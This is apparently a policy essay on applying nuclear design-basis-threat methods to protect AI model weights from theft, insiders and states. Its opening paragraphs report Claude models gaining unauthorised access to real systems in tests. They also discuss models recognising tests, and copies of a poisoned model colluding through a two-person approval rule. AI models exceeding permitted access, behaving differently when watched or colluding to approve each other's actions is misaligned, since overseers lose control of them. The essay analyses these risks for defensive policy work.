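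Models have already exceeded their permissions in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The incidents don't show that a model wanted to harm its developer, but a threat description doesn't need to establish intent, because the same limits on access apply whether an agent is malicious or has misunderstood its task.

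Some nuclear controls transfer to AI agents better than others. A developer can't check an agent's past jobs, but it can test the same model thousands of times and withdraw its access immediately. A new test after each round of training would be the equivalent of a fitness-for-duty check. However, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe hidden misalignment across all situations, but lists as a limit of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

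The two-person rule needs the most care, because it relies on two people having different histories and loyalties, and two copies of one model share the same training. If poisoned data has given the first copy a hidden loyalty, the second probably has it too and may approve whatever the first proposes. A human or a separately trained model should therefore give the second approval for sensitive actions. Anthropic's report lists monitoring, reviews of code changes and protection of the weights among the company's measures against its own models.

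### What strict access would cost

The time spent on approvals depends mostly on how many people need direct access. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers who each handle the weights ten times a day, and each approval takes a colleague 15 minutes. Reviews would take 1,250 hours a day, the work of more than 150 full-time employees. If better tools let 480 of the researchers work without direct access, reviews for the other 20 would take 50 hours a day, the work of about six employees. A developer should therefore build the tools before it requires approvals, because otherwise reviewers will soon approve requests without reading them.

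Compartmentalising knowledge would be even more burdensome. Thiergart thinks that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. She also says that an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are foreign citizens, some perhaps irreplaceable, and that government clearances take too long. She would rather create new checks that foreign employees can pass.

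Limiting how many employees have access to the weights can reduce the risk of theft more than hiring fewer foreigners, which some people may favor because Ding is a Chinese citizen. A foreign government can find it easier to put pressure on someone whose family lives under its control. Suppose that half of the 200 employees with access are foreign and that each foreign employee is three times as likely to steal the weights as an American colleague, whose chance is still 1 in 1,000 a year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 33% a year. Excluding all the foreigners would reduce it to about 10%. Giving access to only 20 people, with the same mix of nationalities, would reduce it to about 4%, and the other 180 could still work for the company.

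## Who defends an AI developer against a foreign state

American nuclear operators don't have to build special defences against a foreign government (10 CFR 50.13). The exemption is tolerable because the armed forces already defend the country against such attacks, and a government that fired a missile at a reactor would expect a war. A foreign intelligence service that copies an AI model takes a much smaller risk. It can try every week in peacetime, and the armed forces don't guard the company's servers.

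If AI developers had the same exemption, nobody in particular would be responsible for stopping the attackers who cause the most concern. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told the House intelligence committee that these attackers have capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match". Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, called it "a recipe for failure" to leave companies to face a state alone. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the companies' security as a national responsibility and not as a private business decision. (Feldman's profile at Just Security, the online journal that published the article, mentions a summer with OpenAI's legal policy team.)

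A government could still make developers responsible for stopping attacks by states. It could also take over the defence against attackers above a certain class, or supply part of the defence inside the company.

### Making the developer stop everyone

Requiring developers to stop foreign intelligence services as well as other attackers would make it clear who was responsible for preventing a theft. Developers also control many of the important safeguards, including who can access the model weights and how fast data can leave their systems. Under this requirement, a developer that could not protect a model against a state would have to keep it on an isolated network or not train it.

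This rule might amount to a ban on models that answer questions over the internet, since RAND did not expect the necessary defences before about 2029. Regulators rarely enforce a rule that every company breaks. They would more likely assume a weaker attacker until the companies could comply, which is how the Department of Energy got its "funding basis threat".

Some weaknesses are also outside any developer's control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) drew on 21 experts for its report on data centres and gave priority to weaknesses that several suppliers share responsibility for. For example, a chip may reveal encryption keys through its power use or electromagnetic signals, but independent researchers can hardly check for this because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

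An AI developer may be unable to replace a supplier. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone found that Chinese factories make most or all of the world's supply of many critical data centre parts. It also described an attack, with details redacted, that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

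Companies have too little reason to pay for strong defences, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having a model stolen this year, and the theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. Better security would cost $300 million and halve the chance of theft. The developer would not buy it, because it would reduce the developer's average loss by only $100 million, even though it would reduce the total average loss by $500 million. A rule could require the developer to buy it, but would not supply the missing hardware.

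### Handing the strongest attackers to the government

The IAEA's method would instead limit the developer's responsibility. Since spies and criminals can break in the same way, the limit should depend on the attackers' resources rather than their nationality. With RAND's classes, for example, a government could require developers to stop a team of ten professionals (OC3), while the government itself takes the main responsibility for state operations with 100 or 1,000 people (OC4 and OC5).

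It's harder to say how the government would defend an AI developer. When armed attackers climb a nuclear plant's fence, an alarm goes off and police or troops can come to fight them, but skilled hackers may not set off any alarm. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have gone unnoticed inside critical American networks for months or even years. Soldiers can't recover a stolen file once it is in another country, so the government has to do most of its work before the theft or far from the company.

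To find foreign spies and their helpers, ideally before they succeed, counterintelligence officials have to know which companies the spies want to reach. Feith says the US government has no systematic way to notice when a private company becomes strategically important. He proposes that the government offer such companies a named contact, voluntary security assessments and help handling suspicious approaches. A company would take on stronger obligations if it later received classified information or sensitive contracts.

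Officials may not know which models need protection, because developers keep their newest ones internal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could know more about those models than American security officials do. It recommends naming one agency to lead on the industry's security, as the Department of Energy does for electricity.

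But investigations often start too late. Arnold points out that prosecutions like the one over Google's AI secrets catch spies after they have got in. Warnings based on intelligence can come earlier, if the government shares them in a form that companies can use.

The government can also disrupt a hacking operation abroad. American law generally forbids companies from breaking into their attackers' computers, but a military or intelligence agency could disable the foreign server where the hackers collect stolen files. That helps only if someone finds the server in time, and the hackers can rent another one.

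Deterrence works less well against secret theft than against missiles. Suppose developers notice 30% of thefts and the government can prove who was behind half of those. A thief then has a 15% chance of being punished. If the stolen model is worth $1 billion to a foreign state, the penalty would have to cost that state more than about $6.7 billion to deter the theft.

Penalties are more promising against companies. An article in Just Security proposes using existing legal powers, in phases of increasing severity, against Chinese firms that train their models on the outputs of American models. Unlike an intelligence service, these firms may have foreign customers and suppliers to lose. But firms and intelligence services may work together. Mahmood told the House committee on China that he expected the most extreme theft of American AI to have substantial support from China's security agencies.

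None of these measures stops a theft that is already under way. Only staff at the developer or its cloud supplier can cut the connection at that moment. The developer therefore has to keep resisting attackers who exceed the limit, just as nuclear guards still have to resist attackers who exceed the DBT.

The developer may also not know which side of the limit an attacker is on. IAPS recounts that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency could have compared the evidence with information the company didn't have. Developers should report every serious intrusion, whoever they think is responsible. IAPS wants them to share near misses as well.

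The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill, would require the NSA to identify "the levels of security, if any," that need substantial government involvement. The NSA would also describe how the government could build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. But the bill rules out using the findings on security levels as authority for regulation. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which became law that December, requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states. This guidance can help a company defend itself, but it doesn't make an agency responsible for stopping attackers the company can't stop.

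### Building the government's share into the company

Nevo's programme, which the Institute for Progress published in 2025, would give developers the means to reach SL5. The White House would coordinate the work over two to three years:

| Area | Main agencies | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, the defence research agency DARPA | Give companies better tools for finding flaws in their code, rewrite insecure programs, develop mathematical proofs that software is safe |
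| Hardware | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department | Share the government's anti-tampering technology, fund more secure chips, trace where components come from |
| Staff | CISA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Design background checks that don't delay hiring too much |
| Buildings | The Departments of Defense and Energy | Study, test and then build SL5 data centres |
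| Operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack important AI systems every quarter as a test, collect intelligence on threats to them |

The mock attacks would be much harsher than commercial ones. The agencies would use software flaws that nobody else knows about, break into buildings, deceive employees and try insiders' passwords. Companies would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. Each time the agencies use a secret flaw, someone may discover it, which could prevent them from using it against a foreign target again.

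The buildings are the largest item in Nevo's proposal. He would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train large new ones. A developer could also move a model to a pilot site in an emergency, if it discovered after training that the model was far more dangerous than expected. The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

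A guarded site comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, because the government would be protecting a particular place. The government could supply soldiers, control construction and check every delivery. Rosen and Covino also want a small pilot for running models securely, to find out whether advanced protection is feasible and what it costs. That is a sensible first step before spending tens of billions on an untested design.

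The timing of a threat description matters because companies are already building data centres. American data centre operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024, according to IAPS, and security is cheaper to include at the start than to add later. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, told Perrigo that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. A threat description issued after construction may apply mainly to buildings that can't meet it.

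Government sites also have weaknesses. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently get into high-security government systems. The think tank CSIS warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that if companies develop AI at laboratories that also do nuclear research, hackers seeking the AI may also learn about the nuclear work. Researchers at a government site would also still leave the building with ideas in their heads.

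Nevo suggests that developers may need exemptions from employment law to screen staff thoroughly, and cites the NRC's rules as a precedent. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based checks would let American companies keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Government help is particularly useful for screening because an employer can't search intelligence files.

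IAPS is less ambitious about buildings and focuses more on standards and research. It recommends that DARPA hire two programme managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains, and that the government find out which data centre parts come from China and move their production elsewhere. A developer could do very little of this alone, whatever its legal duties.

Nevo wants to have these tools ready without deciding yet who must use them. That makes the programme easier to accept, because it doesn't slow anyone down, but it leaves open who is responsible for what. The government could spend billions on secure data centres while developers keep their best models in cheaper ones. Feith's proposed "security compact" defines each side's responsibilities more clearly. The government would provide intelligence, vetting and help during an incident, and the companies would have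 to meet serious standards for access, monitoring and suppliers.

### Who pays, and who is liable

Nuclear operators pay for their guards, and taxpayers pay for the air force. By the same logic, developers would pay for protection up to the design basis threat, and the government would pay for protection beyond it. This division is harder to apply when both kinds of protection are in the same building. If an ordinary secure data centre costs $2 billion and one that can resist a state costs $3 billion, the government could pay the extra $1 billion, but developers would then have a reason to count ordinary security as part of the extra cost.

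A subsidy can still be good value. In the earlier example, the developer would gain $100 million from security that cost $300 million. If the government paid slightly more than $200 million, the developer would buy the security, and everyone else's expected losses would fall by $400 million. Arnold favours presenting such spending as a joint investment rather than a regulatory burden. The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed a non-cash incentive, giving AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they could show they were protected against foreign theft.

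The limit also affects who is liable after a theft. If the developer had to compensate everyone for the full $8 billion, the same $300 million of security would save it $500 million on average, so it would buy the security without a subsidy. If the law excused developers whenever the thief was above the limit, and three-quarters of thefts fell into that category, the security would save the developer only $200 million, and it would again refuse to buy it. Excusing developers for thefts by states could therefore weaken their defences against other thieves too.

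Developers would also have a strong motive to blame a foreign state after every theft, so a court should decide liability by how the theft was done rather than who did it. If a spy agency got in with a stolen password because the developer had not required a second login step, the developer should be liable, since a much weaker attacker could have done the same. The developer should not be liable if the agency had spent years hiding a flaw in a chip. The developer should have to prove from its own records that a much weaker attacker could not have succeeded, because nobody else can prove it.

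A broad exemption would be hard to take back. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticizes legal protections for military suppliers because they can already shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the problem. This criticism concerns faulty models, but developers working closely with the government might ask for similar protection after a theft.

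A law that excused developers above the limit might leave victims with nobody to sue. The White House's executive order of June 2026 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Such a law should also decide who compensates the people harmed.

### What the government could do with its position

Protecting a company gives the protector influence over it. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable showed how strong that influence can be when they led to an 18-day shutdown, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. An agency that also vetted a company's researchers and owned its data centre could pressure it much more quietly. For example, it could delay a few clearances after the company turned down a military contract, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

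Courts and the public may have little chance to object. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies know the details of the government's later framework for reviewing models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told TMD that the public would not know if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used.

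Secrecy about defences is easier to justify than secrecy about what a model can do. Arnold has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but wants the state to classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them. Classification could make theft harder, but it would also stop independent researchers from checking the models for other dangers.

Foreign governments would also react. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China may conclude that American AI companies are effectively part of a national security project, which could leave both countries less secure. Soldiers guarding a company's servers would give Chinese intelligence another reason to think the contents are worth stealing. But the companies are probably targets already, so guards may not change much.

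These objections are stronger against some kinds of help than others. Research on safer chips and warnings about foreign hacking campaigns give the government almost no power over a developer. Quarterly mock attacks give it more, because the testers learn where the company is weak. Owning the building and controlling who may work there give it the most.

A government could therefore offer intelligence and better hardware to every leading developer now, and reserve its own guarded sites for models that a foreign state would make a top priority. A public law should define those models and let a developer appeal to a court if it loses access to a site or an employee fails the vetting. An agency that buys AI for the armed forces should not run the sites, because it could use a developer's dependence to get better terms. For every other model, one named agency should have to give Congress a written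 plan for dealing with attackers above the developer's limit.

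## Where the comparison between nuclear material and model weights fails

Model weights differ from plutonium in ways that affect nearly every step of the DBT method, from choosing which attackers to plan for to deciding whether a defence has failed.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

The operator of a fuel factory can weigh its plutonium and find that some is missing. The police then know what to look for, and if they recover it before the thieves have used it, they undo most of the damage. When someone copies a developer's weights, the developer still has the originals, so nothing is missing. Even if investigators find the copy, they can't show that no others exist.

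The developer therefore can't make up for a failed defense by recovering the stolen weights. If the guards at a nuclear site stop 80% of attempted thefts, and the police recover the material in time in half of the remaining cases, 90% of attempts fail. To get the same result for weights, the developer has to stop 90% of attempts itself.

The IAEA considers a cyber-attack alone "very unlikely to be sufficient" for removing nuclear material, so hackers in its scenarios mostly help people who enter the building. With model weights, a person on site, such as a technician who plugs in a small transmitter, helps the hackers instead. An AI regulator using the IAEA's form would have to start from the form's computer-related rows and treat the physical ones as support.

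The best reply is that a thief still needs hardware to run stolen weights, and hardware can't be copied like a file. Brundage points out that algorithmic secrets are valuable only when used on computing hardware, which governments can control relatively well. The same is true of weights. Restricting the sale of AI chips could hinder a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, but it would do little against a state with its own data centres or a gang that needs only a few rented servers. The developer therefore still has to notice the theft while it is happening, which is why limiting outgoing data matters so much.

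### Models that have to be in use

Plutonium can sit in a vault for years, but a developer earns money from a model only by running it. Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract the weights through the connection. Researchers had already extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries.

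Brundage answers this objection by pointing out that nuclear weapons also have to be ready for use, and that governments have spent billions of dollars making them both available and secure. His better example is the private keys that let browsers check whether a website is genuine. Billions of people rely on these keys, a stolen one could be worth billions of dollars, and their owners routinely keep them safe.

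The example has limits. According to Nevo, decades of trial and error have shown that a key can be used to sign or decrypt 100 million times without leaking, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models. A key is also tiny, so one small sealed device can do the whole calculation, whereas a leading model needs many powerful chips. Brundage acknowledged in 2025 that the chip features meant to protect data during use could not yet handle commercial-size models. His argument supports paying for better hardware, but it doesn't show that today's hardware is good enough.

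A popular model may also run in many places. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes how customers reach American models through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. A reseller may only pass questions along, but a cloud provider that runs the model on its own servers needs the weights. Each site that receives the weights has the whole model, whereas dividing 50 kilograms of plutonium among five sites leaves ten kilograms at each.

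The least secure site then matters most. If four sites each have a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen and the fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 13.5%. Halving the risk at all four better sites reduces the overall chance only to 11.8%, while halving the risk at the fifth reduces it to 8.7%.

However, a DBT doesn't have to be limited to a single site. The IAEA wrote its guide for shippers and carriers as well as for the operators of buildings, and a state can write a DBT for nuclear fuel carried by lorry. An AI regulator could similarly require every company with a usable copy of the weights to defend it against the same kind of attacker.

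### Attackers who improve between reviews

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that the models can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range with a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at this range, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

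The simulated company in the UK cybersecurity test produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so it somewhat resembles an AI developer. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens, according to 凤凰网's *英国监管机构测试：GPT-6网络攻击能力出现“重大跃升”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' reporting. RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, has a budget of $1,000, enough for about 20 such runs.

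The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. The results therefore don't show that the models could avoid detection at a company with a good security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still considered the results important enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC thinks the latest models could probably break into some British companies' networks without human help.

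The April and December results are at most eight months apart, but the IAEA suggests reviewing a DBT every 12 to 18 months. A DBT written for AI developers in March 2026 would not yet be due for its first regular review.

Criminals and suspected state hackers already use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that AI helps attackers at every stage of an operation, letting them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so these cases may understate what attackers will soon be able to do.

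Safeguards on those models only delay the problem until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese "open-weight" models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models (usable only through the developer's service) released four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the lag stays the same, by about July 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, before a DBT written in December 2026 has had its first review.

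A description based on people and money would go out of date especially fast, because the same $1,000 buys a stronger attack every few months. A government could instead define the attackers' tools relative to what is available, for example by describing ten people with $1 million and the best model that anyone can download. This attacker would become stronger with each better open-weight release, without the government having to issue a new DBT.

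The IAEA's method already allows for sudden changes, since a state can review a DBT early and prepare raised threat levels in advance. A result like AISI's could trigger both an early review and a move to a raised threat level. Tests of closed models also give a regulator several months' warning of what amateurs will be able to do, which nuclear regulators rarely get. The warning is less useful against states, which may have strong models of their own.

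The same progress makes testing cheaper. A developer could have an AI model attack a copy of its network every night for $50 a run, while nuclear plants hold mock attacks every three years. But a model that fails to break in may be missing the same weakness every night, so the developer would still need human testers.

### No agreed measure of harm

A nuclear regulator drafting a DBT starts from the harm it wants to prevent. Physicists can calculate how much radiation would escape from a damaged reactor, and the law can set the amount of plutonium that needs the strictest protection. The danger from a kilogram of plutonium also doesn't depend on what other people own.

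There is no agreed measure of the harm from a stolen model. Even RAND's levels for algorithmic insights describe only what a company would need to protect an insight against a given attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately let others judge which level each insight deserves.

The harm from a stolen model also changes over time. The model adds less danger once anyone can download an equally capable one, but a thief can make it more dangerous by training it further or giving it better tools. A regulator would have to estimate both effects, and neither depends on what the developer does.

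Without a measure, the government can't properly complete the first drafting task. In the nuclear example, it could drop the protesters because they had no way to cause an unacceptable release of radiation. It can't drop a small gang of fraudsters on the same grounds without knowing what harm they could do with the model. It would have to guess which groups to drop, and keeping them all may make developers pay for more protection than they need.

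But nuclear regulators also make political choices. Analysts can use physics to predict the size of a release, but each state decides what release is unacceptable. The IAEA advises states to consider a DBT wherever they judge that the consequences of an attack would be severe, even outside its usual categories. An AI regulator could therefore begin with a rough measure and improve it.

For example, a regulator could put a model in the highest category if it can break into a well-defended network without help and no open-weight model can do the same. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably qualify now but leave the category when an open-weight model caught up. This test would cover only hacking. Researchers can't safely let someone make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps, so the regulator would need indirect evidence of that danger.

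### Getting a similar model without stealing it

An AI company's customers can train a rival model on its model's answers, a technique called distillation, however well the company guards the weights. Nuclear plants don't face this problem, because their customers cannot make plutonium from the electricity they buy.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Those exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which made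 the accusations.

The NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies in their September advisory and call distillation the "critical core" of those companies' AI development. They say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The companies allegedly reached American models through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a request comes from, and switched routes when one was blocked.

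How much distillation contributes is less clear. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real progress of their own and that benchmark scores can't separate that progress from the gains due to distillation. In 2025, Brundage thought people sometimes overstated the effect. He noted that DeepSeek's R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models, even if DeepSeek had distilled one of them.

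A DBT for weight theft is unsuited to stopping paying customers who distill a model. The agencies instead recommend that developers share information with cloud providers and resellers, subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, and look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance. Changing answers is risky because customers whom the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers too.

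A rival can also wait for a good open-weight model. Several groups have measured how far these models trail the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies a similar method to hacking alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model first reached the open-weight leader's current score.

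| Who measured it | Ability | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Earlier estimate | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

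The lead is short, but these figures don't show that it is steadily shrinking. The general lag has stayed at three or four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, but Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's new range. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the difference between their figures may not mean much.

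The comparisons also start from the day a closed model becomes public, though Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Suppose a developer keeps a finished model private for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after the release. Stealing the weights on the day the model is finished gives a thief a seven-month advantage, which falls to one month if the theft happens three months after the release. By contrast, stolen plutonium would still be useful to a bomb maker decades later.

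A developer should therefore protect a model most strongly before its release, when outsiders can't yet distil it, and could relax some of the measures as open-weight models catch up. The strictest protection is also more practical before release, because a private model doesn't have to serve millions of customers. Even in seven months, a state could do a lot of harm with a model that finds flaws no one else knows about.

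### What carries over

Brundage's case for protecting weights still holds despite most of these differences, because a developer can keep weights in a small number of guarded places. A DBT is therefore much better suited to protecting weights than to protecting algorithmic insights.

His standard for success, that stealing a model should cost much more than building an equivalent one, is also useful. He argues that security has achieved something similar for nuclear weapons. This aim is more realistic than making theft impossible, but distillation and open-weight models can give rivals a cheaper alternative to both stealing and building. Suppose a rival could train an equivalent model for $2 billion, or distil a slightly weaker one for $300 million. If theft costs $500 million, a rival who would accept the weaker model already has a cheaper option, so making theft more expensive hardly affects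 that rival. Raising the cost still matters against a state that wants the original model immediately, so the regulator should choose the attacker in the DBT with that state in mind.

The nuclear precedent for international cooperation applies only partly to model weights. Brundage recalls that the United States and Russia worked together to secure nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed, because almost nobody benefits from an unsecured bomb. But a government may benefit a great deal if a rival fails to secure its model. Rival governments would still have reason to keep a dangerous model away from weaker attackers such as criminals, so they could share defences against them.

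The comparison is strongest for tampering. Someone who wants to change how a model treats other people has to reach the developer's own weights, code or training data, much as a saboteur has to reach a reactor's equipment. Distilling the model or waiting for an open-weight one wouldn't let them do this.
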